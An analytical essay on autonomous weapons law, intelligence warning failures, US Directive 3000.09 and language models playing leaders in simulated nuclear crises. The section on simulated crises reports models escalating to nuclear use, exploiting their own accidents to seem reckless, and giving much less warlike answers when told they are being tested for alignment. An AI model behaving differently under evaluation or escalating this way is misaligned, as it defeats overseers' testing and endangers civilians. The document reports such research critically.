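A commander can decide in advance how many civilian deaths to accept, provided the situation doesn't change much. Suppose a commander accepts up to two civilian deaths to destroy a rocket launcher that is about to fire on a town. Three hours later the launcher is empty and its crew have left. A person who saw this would probably reconsider, but a limit in the software would stay at two.

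The treaty also says that attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military, but it doesn't specify to whom this must be apparent. If the duty applied only when a person noticed, an army could escape it by making sure nobody was watching, which can't be what the drafters wanted. It makes more sense to expect armies to use what their sensors detect, either by showing it to someone who can stop the attack or by building a weapon that can stop itself.

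### Responsibility when nobody intended the killing

Suppose an autonomous weapon kills a farmer on a tractor that matched its profile for a tank. The engineers had written the software years before, and the officer who activated it believed the area was empty. War crimes generally require a guilty state of mind, but nobody intended to kill the farmer, and a court can't punish the weapon. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that this gap makes such weapons unethical, because someone should be answerable for every death in war.

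One reply draws on command responsibility, under which commanders can be guilty of crimes by their troops if they knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine doesn't fit autonomous weapons well, because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine can't commit one. It could apply to a general who ignored an officer's criminal misuse of the weapon, but governments or courts would have to extend it to cover the weapon's own errors.

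Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, fits better. An officer who sends a heat-seeking drone to find targets along a road full of refugees' cars can be reckless without wanting to kill any refugees. In 2003 the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that wilful attacks on civilians include reckless ones. The International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge, which most lawyers take to exclude recklessness, so the officer might be guilty under the tribunal's standard but not under the Court's.

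An officer isn't reckless merely for knowing that mistakes will happen. If tests show that one attack in 50 hits a civilian vehicle, an officer who orders 100 attacks has about an 87% chance of hitting at least one. Many artillery barrages are also likely to harm civilians, and the law allows expected civilian harm if it isn't excessive. A court would have to ask whether a careful officer would have accepted that risk for those targets. It could answer only if the army had tested the weapon honestly and told the officer the results.

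Wood places responsibility with whoever deploys the weapon, since that person can predict roughly what it will do. That seems right for an officer who knew the weapon's limits. If a manufacturer hid a fault, or testers never tried the weapon near tractors, more of the blame belongs with them. Conn and colleagues propose recording who made which decisions from design to use, much as aviation investigators review an aircraft's whole history after a crash. Such records would make it harder for contributors to blame one another, as they did after Minab.

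In some cases nobody would deserve punishment for a death, because no reasonable test would have found the fault that caused it. A government can still pay compensation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of Iranians killed on flight 655, without admitting legal liability. No court had convicted anyone, although a captain had authorised the launch himself.

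## Judging whether a state will attack and whether to go to war

Iran's government insisted that the Americans had shot down flight 655 on purpose. Governments, like ships' crews, have to infer hostile intent from outside. They usually have weeks or months and far more evidence, but some have still missed attacks that were coming or feared attacks that nobody was planning. Soviet intelligence officers were already using a computer to help with this judgement in the early 1980s. Researchers now run simulated nuclear crises in which language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, play national leaders.

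### Troop counts and evidence of a decision

Warning analysts try to tell their government about an attack early enough for it to respond. They usually start with capability, using satellite images and intercepted signals to count the troops, tanks and aircraft near a border and work out how soon those forces could attack. An army that needs ten more days to bring up its fuel cannot launch a full invasion tomorrow, even if its leader wants to.

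A count of troops can't show whether a leader has decided to attack. Russia massed about 100,000 troops near Ukraine in spring 2021 and then pulled many of them back. It massed a similar number that autumn and invaded in February 2022. Analysts therefore look for preparations that would be wasteful if no attack were coming. An exercise needs tanks and fuel, but there is little need for large stocks of fresh blood, which keep for only about six weeks. In January 2022 American officials told Reuters that Russia had moved blood supplies towards the border. An intercepted order or a source in the leader's office would be better evidence, but analysts often have neither.

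Analysts can revise the probability of an attack with each new piece of evidence, as a Bayesian network does for an approaching aircraft, but their starting estimate matters as much as the evidence. Suppose that troops at the border, blood supplies and an intercepted order are together 150 times more likely if the leader has decided to attack than if not. An analyst who started at 10% would then reach 94%, while a colleague who started at 1%, convinced that the leader was bluffing, would reach only 60%.

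If a government is warned of an attack and prepares for it, but no attack comes, nobody can easily tell whether the warning was wrong or the preparations deterred the attacker. In spring 1973, Egypt seemed to be preparing for war, and Israel raised its readiness at some expense. No attack came, which strengthened the reputation of Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, who had thought war unlikely. Zeira again thought war unlikely that autumn, but Egypt and Syria attacked in October.

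### Israel in 2023 and Ukraine in 2022

Israeli intelligence obtained a Hamas plan for a large attack more than a year before Hamas carried it out. The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the document, about 40 pages long, described a barrage of rockets, drones to knock out the cameras and remote-controlled guns along the border, and gunmen crossing by paraglider, motorcycle and on foot. It did not give a date for the attack. In July 2023 an analyst in Israel's signals-intelligence unit warned that a Hamas training exercise closely matched the plan, but a colonel dismissed the scenario as imaginary.

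Israel's leaders mostly believed that Hamas did not want a major war. Hamas had stayed out of two recent rounds of fighting between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and thousands of Gazans had permits to work in Israel. Officers who read the plan also thought Hamas couldn't carry it out. Each mistake probably reinforced the other. Officers who thought Hamas was deterred had little reason to ask whether it could break through the border, and those who thought it couldn't were inclined to see its training as bravado. On 7 October thousands of fighters crossed the border, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages.

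The plan looks more decisive in hindsight than it could have at the time, because armed groups and armies write many plans they never use. The exercise was better evidence, since it showed Hamas putting time and effort into this plan. Israel could have put more troops on the border without being sure an attack was coming.

Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, American intelligence agencies judged Vladimir Putin's intent well. By autumn 2021 they had concluded that he was planning a large invasion, and in November President Biden sent the head of the CIA to Moscow to warn against it. On 18 February 2022 Biden said he was convinced that Putin had decided to invade, and Russia did so six days later.

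Washington judged capability much less accurately than intent, though capability is supposed to be easier to judge. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, reportedly told members of Congress that Kyiv could fall within 72 hours. Russian troops never took the city and had left its outskirts by early April. Satellite images had given a correct count of Russian vehicles but could not show how badly crews had maintained them, how poorly commanders had prepared their troops, or how hard Ukrainians would fight.

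French intelligence made nearly the opposite mistake. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told Le Monde in March 2022 that French analysts had expected Russia to choose another option because conquering Ukraine would bring such heavy losses. Their estimate of the losses was closer than the Americans', but they were wrong about the attack because Putin seems to have expected a quick victory. To predict what a leader will do, analysts need to know what the leader believes about both armies, even if those beliefs are wrong.

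### Operation RYAN and its computer model

In 1981 Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, told its officers that the United States was preparing for a nuclear first strike. The KGB and Soviet military intelligence then began Operation RYAN, named from the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack". Officers abroad had to watch for signs of preparation, such as lights on late in government offices or blood drives. East German records from late 1984 list 292 such signs.

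Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain, later said that many officers doubted an attack was coming but reported alarming signs because Moscow had asked for them. Officials in Moscow, he said, then took the reports as confirmation. An officer who filed nothing would have looked lazy, so the number of reports was a poor measure of danger.

The KGB also had a computer model that weighed about 40,000 pieces of military, economic and political data, according to a 1990 report by the US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015. It fixed American strength at 100 and scored Soviet strength against it. The model's experts thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the score had reportedly fallen to 45.

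That score measured relative power. Its designers supplied the judgement of intent by assuming that the United States would be tempted to attack once it was far enough ahead. A slump in the Soviet economy could therefore have raised the apparent danger of an American attack even if American intentions had not changed. Evidence about President Reagan's decisions would have been far more useful than additional economic data.

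Historians disagree about how much RYAN contributed to the war scare of 1983. That November, NATO forces rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet commanders put some aircraft in East Germany and Poland on higher alert. The advisory board concluded that the United States might have put relations with Moscow "on a hair trigger". Nate Jones, who has published many of the documents, also thinks the danger was real. Simon Miles argues that RYAN was still being built in 1983 and that Soviet leaders did not expect an attack during the exercise. The alert shows that some commanders took precautions but is weak evidence of what the leadership believed. Gordievsky's account shows that RYAN was badly designed, whichever historian is right.

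### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellite data indicated that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The system rated the alarm as highly reliable, but Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, on duty at the warning centre south of Moscow, told his superiors that it was false. The satellites had probably detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds that looked like the flames of missile engines.

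Petrov later gave several reasons. He thought that an American government starting a nuclear war would fire hundreds of missiles, not five. The satellite system was new, and he did not trust it. Ground radar had not confirmed the launch, but this was weaker evidence because missiles at that stage would still have been below its horizon. He recalled being only about half sure.

His argument about numbers came from thinking about the attacker's purpose. It gave him good reason to doubt a full first strike, but not an accidental launch or a small strike on Moscow's leaders. A programmer could have written the same rule into the software, so that it applied even when the officer on shift hadn't thought of it. But someone had to think of the rule first, and it wouldn't have helped if the next false alarm had shown 200 missiles.

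Petrov did not control any missiles, and his superiors would have looked for other evidence before launching, so the claim that he alone prevented a war goes too far. But they would have had only minutes to decide. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier, and relations with Washington were very bad. A report of a real attack would have been dangerous even if someone had corrected it in time.

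### When the law lets a state strike first

A government that expects an attack may want to strike first. The United Nations Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers read this to mean that the attack must have begun. Others, including those of the American and British governments, think a state may also act against an imminent attack. They often cite the American statesman Daniel Webster. After British forces destroyed the steamer Caroline in 1837, he wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming", with no time for deliberation.

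On the stricter reading of imminence, a government needs evidence that the other side has decided on a particular attack and will carry it out soon. Capability alone can't make an attack imminent, or every nuclear power could lawfully bomb the others. Capability and hostility together aren't enough either, since many rivals have had both for decades. Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a broader test in 2012. Under his test, a government weighs how immediate and how probable the attack is, whether it is part of a pattern, how much harm the attack would do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it.

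Under the broader test, a machine's forecast could count as evidence of how probable an attack is. Erskine and Miller (2026) report in *Computer says, “war”* that the consultancy Rhombus Power and contractors working with American special forces have tested programs that try to predict attacks. Rhombus has said that its software gave an 80% chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine months in advance. Even if that is true, one success is weak evidence that the software is reliable, because the invasion favours a forecaster who said 80% over one who says 50% about everything by only 1.6 to 1.

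The meaning of an 80% forecast also depends on what went into it. A forecast based on troop counts and the history of similar disputes shows that states in this position often attack. If the software found an order to fire at dawn, officials can treat the order itself as evidence, check it, and show it to other governments. A government could reasonably use a forecast to decide where to look, but a forecast alone should not satisfy a test of imminence.

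If a government strikes first because AI has interpreted troop movements as preparation for an attack, it is almost impossible to show afterwards that the AI was wrong, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the strike (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, *Integrators at War*, 2025). A government can still check the forecasts it does not act on, such as several hundred predictions of border clashes and missile tests, but a program that predicts clashes well might predict wars poorly.

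### When a machine fires without a decision to go to war

Suppose an automatic gun guarding a border shoots two soldiers from the neighbouring country, and nobody on either side ordered an attack. Legal researcher Maya Brehm (2017) considers such a case in *Defending the Boundary*, a report for the Geneva Academy. She argues that an armed conflict between states requires a close link between the violence and a state's intent to fight. If nobody deployed the gun for that purpose, its shots cannot start an armed conflict in the legal sense. Human rights law, which is much stricter about killing than the law of war, would then continue to govern the gun's use.

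Brehm draws on the lawyer Djemila Carron, who makes a similar argument about mines. Laying a mine hurts nobody at the time, and when it explodes months later, the link to a government's intent may be too remote. But Carron accepts that a state whose soldiers come under fire may reasonably presume that the attack was deliberate. Brehm concludes that such weapons carry a real risk of escalation even if they can't legally start a war by themselves.

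The legal answer depends on what the weapon's owner intended, which the other government can't see. An aggressor could blame a software fault, just as an innocent government would. To be believed, the innocent government would have to do things an aggressor would avoid, such as switching off its other guns at once and letting foreign investigators read the weapon's records.

Experts may also be less forgiving of a machine's mistake than the law is. Just Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* describes research suggesting that national security experts are more inclined to escalate after an error by an AI-directed system, such as an accidental shootdown, than after the same error by a human. Much of the difference may come from a desire to punish a rival for letting a machine decide to kill. In Brehm's argument, the machine's mistake is a reason to see no hostile intent,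 but these experts seem to blame the government for delegating the decision. Their reaction is understandable, since the government had months to decide whether to delegate, while an operator may have had only seconds to decide whether to fire. But it would also give governments a reason to claim that a person had fired when a machine had.

Delegating decisions to machines can also interfere with signals between states. States often try to show resolve without starting a fight, for example by firing a warning shot, and this works only if the other side understands the signal. A crew might back away after such a shot, but Erskine and Miller describe a scenario by the law professor Ashley Deeks in which an autonomous underwater vehicle doesn't recognise one and the encounter grows into a war.

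Automation could make some threats more believable, however. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, argue that AI could make nuclear threats more effective. An enemy may hope that a leader will lose their nerve, but cannot hope this of a machine that retaliates automatically. With such a machine, though, nobody in Petrov's position could stop a false alarm from triggering retaliation. Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons.

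### Language models in simulated crises

Early experiments with language models as national leaders were discouraging. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models each run eight imaginary countries for 14 days, and all five tended to escalate, sometimes suddenly. The same year, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China and found the models more aggressive. Both studies used models that developers have long since replaced.

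The most detailed recent experiment is by Kenneth Payne of King's College London. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, which made 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides:

1. assessed the situation and the opponent;
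2. predicted the opponent's next move;
3. announced what they intended to do;
4. chose what they would actually do, without seeing the other side's choice.

The models chose from written descriptions of 30 actions. Payne scored each action from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war, but did not show the models the scores. The first use of a tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon scored 450.

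| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicting the opponent's move | 85 points | 97 points | 149 points |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Games in which it reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |
| Games won without a deadline | 100% | 0% | 25% |
| Games won with a deadline | 33% | 75% | 38% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for threats and warnings, which Payne's paper counts separately. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game sometimes replaced a player's choice with a more extreme one to simulate an accident.

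The average errors would be easier to interpret alongside those of a simple forecaster, such as one that always predicted that the opponent would repeat its last move. The models made some of their worst predictions when the stakes were highest. On turn 11 of a 12-turn game, Claude was well ahead and assessed that GPT-5.2's resolve might be weakening, because GPT-5.2 had not carried out an earlier nuclear threat. Claude predicted a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened a full strategic strike and won. Israel's leaders made a similar mistake when they took Hamas's past restraint as a sign of what it would do next.

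The simulated accidents tested judgements of intent most directly. They occurred in 86% of the games. The opponent saw an escalation, but only the player whose move had changed knew that it was unintended. Some models then tried to exploit their own accidents by letting the opponent think they were reckless.

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. None of the models ever chose one of the eight actions that involved a concession, even when they were losing badly. Payne suggests that they may have learned to treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Another explanation is that, under the game's rules, a player who will certainly lose on the last turn gives up nothing by gambling, because the fate of the simulated cities doesn't matter once the game is over. GPT-5.2's behaviour fits this explanation, since its median peak score was 175 in games without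 a deadline and 900 in games with one. But the deadlines came with different scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effects.

No people played Payne's game, so it can't show whether human leaders would have done better. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students in four exercises that American universities had run. The models were given the same briefings and lists of actions as the students. They chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so random picks would match the students between 17% and 33% of the time, which is about how often the models matched them in the second round. Both the models and the students chose harsher actions in the second round. The students were not experienced leaders,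 so a disagreement doesn't show which side chose badly.

The models can also differ a good deal. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated conflicts with three older models. All three chose to strike some civilian targets, but Llama 3.1 averaged 3.5 such strikes per simulation and Gemini 2.5 averaged 0.9. A government picking between products could therefore be choosing a higher or lower risk to civilians, perhaps without realising it.

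### How much the wording matters

Some researchers think the alarm about escalation is premature. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the Rivera experiment with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Making its output less random cut the average escalation score by 48%. Prompting it to reason privately about ways to de-escalate before each move cut the score by 57% and ended its use of nuclear weapons.

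These precautions are easy and useful. But Elbaum and Panter measured only escalation, not whether the countries achieved their aims, so a leader who always surrendered would have scored very well. The result also shows that a user can make a model's advice more peaceful with a single sentence, and an official could presumably use a different sentence to make it more warlike.

A sentence in the prompt can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 newer models to rate how willing they were to start a war, from 0 to 100. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and economic cost, and collected 12,800 answers. The average rating was 20.7. When he added one sentence telling the models that he was testing their alignment with human values, the average fell to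 7.3, and all 20 models became less willing.

The sentence also changed which factor influenced the models most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20, but adding it made civilian deaths the largest influence on 12. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. An army that tests a model openly may therefore approve one that gives different advice in a crisis. Even the lower average is troubling. The imaginary war was meant to force another government to change its policy, and the prompt mentioned no attack to defend against, so a lawful adviser should have answered close to zero.

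League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed states, and argue in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* that nobody yet knows why the models escalate. The cause could be the training data, the instructions or the rules of the game. The remedy depends on the cause, because a better prompt won't correct escalation that comes from training, and retraining won't help if the game rewards reckless play.

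### Whether leaders should take a machine's advice on war

The argument for AI advice is that people make these decisions badly. Leaders get tired and frightened, and they look for evidence that supports what they already believe. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution, accepts that AI could improve early warning and reduce the influence of fear, anger and fatigue, but in *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* she is more worried about overconfidence. In a wargame she ran, players routinely overestimated what a cyber weapon could do, which made them more likely to strike first at an enemy's nuclear arsenal. Leaders who were as overconfident in AI could start a war they wrongly expect to win.

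A human analyst noticed that Hamas's exercise matched its plan, and software would have had a good chance of noticing too. The warning failed because a more senior officer rejected it. A program's warning might have been harder to dismiss, or much easier if the program had raised 50 false alarms that year. If its designers had believed that Hamas was deterred, they might also have built that belief into the program, as the KGB's experts built their fear of an American attack into theirs.

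Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, warn that AI could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and overwhelm them with information during a crisis. The objection about speed is serious when leaders have only minutes to decide, as after a missile warning, but it is weaker for most decisions to go to war. Washington had about four months to think about Ukraine, which was enough time to question an AI's answer, run the same question through several models and send someone to Moscow. But leaders can choose to give up that time if they come to believe that the side with faster software will win.

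The United States has 18 intelligence organisations, and Erskine and Miller expect that many will use their own AI systems, so a president could also receive conflicting forecasts in the middle of a crisis. That could help, because the disagreement would show the president that the answer is uncertain. Agreement would be weaker evidence than it seemed if the agencies had all bought their models from the same few companies.

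Glenn Matlin, a wargame researcher, takes the firmest view, arguing in *Position* (2026) that no government should let a wargame using language models influence its plans or its response to a crisis without a documented safety case that outsiders can audit. In such games, a model may determine both what a country attempts and whether the attempt succeeds, so one mistaken assumption about war can shape the whole result. Matlin also warns of "decision laundering", in which a leader who already wants a war reruns the game until it supports one, then presents the result as independent advice.

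Matlin's standard is sensible for software that recommends whether to fight. It seems too strict for a model that only lists reasons why an analyst might be wrong, since officials can check each reason. Listing objections would also be a better use of AI than asking it for a verdict, because it works against the confirmation bias that contributed to the failure in 2023. But an official can ignore the objections as easily as the colonel ignored the analyst, so someone senior would have to answer them in writing.

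Written answers would also help anyone investigating the decision later. Britain's inquiry into the 2003 invasion of Iraq could examine minutes, letters and intelligence assessments to see who had believed what. An inquiry into a war that began partly on a model's advice would also need the exact version of the model, every question officials asked it, and the answers they discarded.

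## Rules on where human judgement must enter

A written record of a model's advice helps an inquiry only after a war has begun. Governments have also tried to settle in advance which military decisions a person must make. Most of their rules apply to weapons that fire. The rules largely leave out software that finds and ranks targets, although a wrong entry on a target list can kill as many people as a faulty weapon.

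### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires engineers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive's glossary does not define this phrase. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings.

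It is fair not to set one level of human judgement for every weapon, because the time available to decide varies. A ship's gun may have five seconds to stop a missile, while a drone that circles for nine hours leaves time to ask someone. But such a vague standard makes it very hard for an outsider to show that a weapon fails it. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic made this complaint about both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons.

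Other parts of the directive are more concrete:

- Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts.
- The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator.
- Trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily and have clear procedures for switching functions on and off.
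- Lawyers must review the weapon, and the people who use it must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement.

These rules require the design to allow human judgement, but they don't require a person to approve each shot. A commander can exercise that judgement hours earlier by choosing the weapon, the area and the duration. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive bans no autonomous weapons and that the words "human in the loop" never appear in Pentagon policy.

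The Department of Defense says in *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* that the directive is meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or things that the commander did not mean to hit. An autonomous weapon that destroys the kind of target its commander intended has not failed in this sense, even if nobody saw the target first. The directive leaves hostile intent to the rules of engagement. A weapon that cannot judge intent could therefore comply with the directive, provided that commanders use it only where those rules don't require that judgement.

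### Which weapons need senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before the armed forces use them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

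The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons. It also exempts supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles against objects such as incoming missiles, but not against people. The 2023 revision extended this exemption to the defence of uncrewed vehicles. Applied to the kinds of weapon described earlier, the rules work out roughly like this:

| Weapon | How the directive treats it | Senior review? |
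|---|---|---|
| Missile fired at one aircraft that a pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Phalanx gun defending a crewed ship in automatic mode | Supervised defence against objects | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any radar of a certain type | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Uncrewed fighter free to attack anything labelled hostile in an area | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Landmine | Outside the directive | No |
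| Separate software that compiles a target list | Outside the directive | No |

The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks, instead of individual targets. A whole class of targets, such as one model of tank, does not qualify. The rule is harder to apply when the group changes after the operator selects it. Just Security gives the example of a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. At 30 km an hour, they could be anywhere within 10 km, an area of about 314 square kilometres. If the drones search that area for single tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose. It would be safer to treat the search as a new attack that needs a new decision, because the first decision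 did not cover other vehicles in that area.

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The duty to design for human judgement still applies under a waiver, but senior officials no longer check that it has been met. The Harvard clinic calls this a loophole, and it is a large one because urgent need is common in war. Outsiders can't tell how often deputy secretaries have used the waiver. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

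### Why targeting software falls outside

The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", but it covers software inside a weapon that identifies or ranks possible targets for an operator. If Maven recommends a building, an officer approves it and a missile flies to the coordinates, the missile is exempt from senior review because a person selected the target. The directive does not require anyone to check whether that person had an hour or 43 seconds to decide. The exemption therefore assumes that an operator's selection is a real judgement, which is doubtful for an officer hurrying through a long list.

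CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating the software-run kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, which would bring the software under the rules. The advantage is that reviewers would examine the stage where much of the choosing happens. One objection is that a kill chain includes maps, message systems and programs that summarise documents, and developers may update these every week, too often for three of the Pentagon's most senior officials to review every update. A narrower rule could cover only software that nominates or ranks targets, and require a new review when its data sources or thresholds change substantially. Just Security notes that even then it is unclear where AI agents that propose whole courses of action to a commander would belong.

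One existing document, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, and says that states should train the people who use them to avoid automation bias. The United States launched it in 2023, and dozens of other countries have endorsed it. But it is not binding, and no one inspects whether the training happens.

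### The revision ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The order is part of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which aims to speed up the use of AI across the armed forces and intelligence agencies. No new version was publicly known by 8 December, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force, though the Pentagon may have finished a draft without announcing it.

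The memorandum suggests what a revision might emphasise. It requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it as needed. An army could meet that definition by noticing a wrong attack afterwards and fixing the software. The directive's current wording requires more, because it concerns judgement over the use of force itself. Replacing human judgement with controllability would therefore be a much larger change than it sounds. The memorandum doesn't order this change. It also requires agencies to write a separate policy for AI in national security systems generally, which could cover decision-support systems even if the directive does not.

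Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona, a former Marine, objected to the pace. In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later, Gallego (2026) warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that, because American forces depend on bases and overflight rights in other countries, an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing local people in the hope that their government would expel the Americans. The adversary would only need to find something harmless that the weapon would attack.

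Gallego asked for answers to his six questions by 26 June. DefenseScoop's report *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* covered the letter but didn't mention a reply. Two of the questions named decision-support systems, including one about how the new directive would prevent friendly fire caused by their recommendations. The present directive mostly doesn't apply to these systems.

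The definitions need work, and officials who know the directive could fix several of them within the 90-day deadline. It is harder to see how they could also use that time to study what new weapons might do under enemy interference.

The Pentagon has set internal deadlines for creating an Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September as a way to get drones and robots into service faster. According to a memo described in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command should start work by 1 October 2027. Under the memo, Hegseth is expected to delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't pass the necessary law.

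### The 2027 defence bill

In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a version of the annual defence bill that would put rules on human judgement into law, where the Pentagon could not change them alone. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the language to a bill by the Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the Republican majority accepted. The committee also drew on a proposal by Senator Mark Kelly. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly wanted people to keep authority over lethal force.

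| Subject | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's text |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design must allow "appropriate levels" | Staff must exercise "appropriate levels", and commanders must have "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Stopping an attack | Clear procedures for switching functions off | A way to intervene or stop, plus a fail-safe for manual control |
| Records | Relevant staff can audit the technology | The system keeps the data and logic behind target selection |
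| Mistakes | Testing and monitoring | A central store of data on failures and near misses |
| Nuclear launch | No rule | No use of AI or autonomy for the decision to launch or detonate |

The first row shows a real change, because the directive covers what engineers must make possible, while the Senate text would require the Pentagon to ensure that people actually use their judgement. The second row could matter even more. Under a strict reading, a drone that hunts radars without a radio link could not comply, because nobody could stop it. The committee probably didn't mean to ban such weapons, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI.

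The rules would need people to enforce them. The committee gives the Pentagon's independent test office a large role in testing, but the department's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The bill would also permit a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the Senate bill, its commander would be the main authority for testing those systems in operational conditions. The commander would also be responsible for getting drones into service quickly, which would create a conflict of interest in deciding whether they pass.

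It is unclear how far the Senate's rules would apply to decision-support systems. The Arms Control Association describes a framework for military AI as well as autonomous weapons, whereas PolicyRisk describes rules for autonomy and AI "in weapons". The House Armed Services Committee went further on this point by proposing to extend the directive to mission planning. An earlier subcommittee text had separate sections on updating autonomy policy and reporting AI incidents.

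The latest text is the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), printed on 8 December. It comes with a joint explanatory statement, which usually means that House and Senate negotiators have agreed on a compromise. Its parts on procurement and research include standards for autonomous defences against small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and a plan for army units built around drones. Human judgement, targeting software and nuclear launch do not appear in any section heading in those two parts. This is weak evidence that negotiators dropped the rules, because the House subcommittee had put its provision in a later part, on cyberspace. But negotiators often weaken or remove committee language at this stage, so the June text is a poor guide to what will become law.

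### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Companies can also set limits on how armed forces use their products, as Anthropic tried to do in early 2026. Maven already used Anthropic's model Claude, and the company's terms ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In January the Pentagon decided that AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. It asked Anthropic to change its contract, but Anthropic refused.

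Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that select and attack targets with no person involved. He did not rule out such weapons in the future and offered to help with research on them. The Pentagon replied that it did not want to build weapons that work without human involvement, but that a private company should not decide how the armed forces use what they buy.

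The two sides were therefore closer on autonomous weapons than the quarrel suggested, and differed over who should control the limit. Part of the Pentagon's case is strong, because voters can remove a government but not a supplier, and a commander can't rely on a tool that the supplier may withdraw during an operation. But "any lawful use" gives less protection than it seems to, because Directive 3000.09 is only a policy and no American statute generally bans fully autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon rewrote or waived the directive, the same contract would allow a use that is against its policy today. A supplier also knows of weaknesses in its product that a buyer may not, which is why manufacturers of ordinary equipment state what it isn't fit for.

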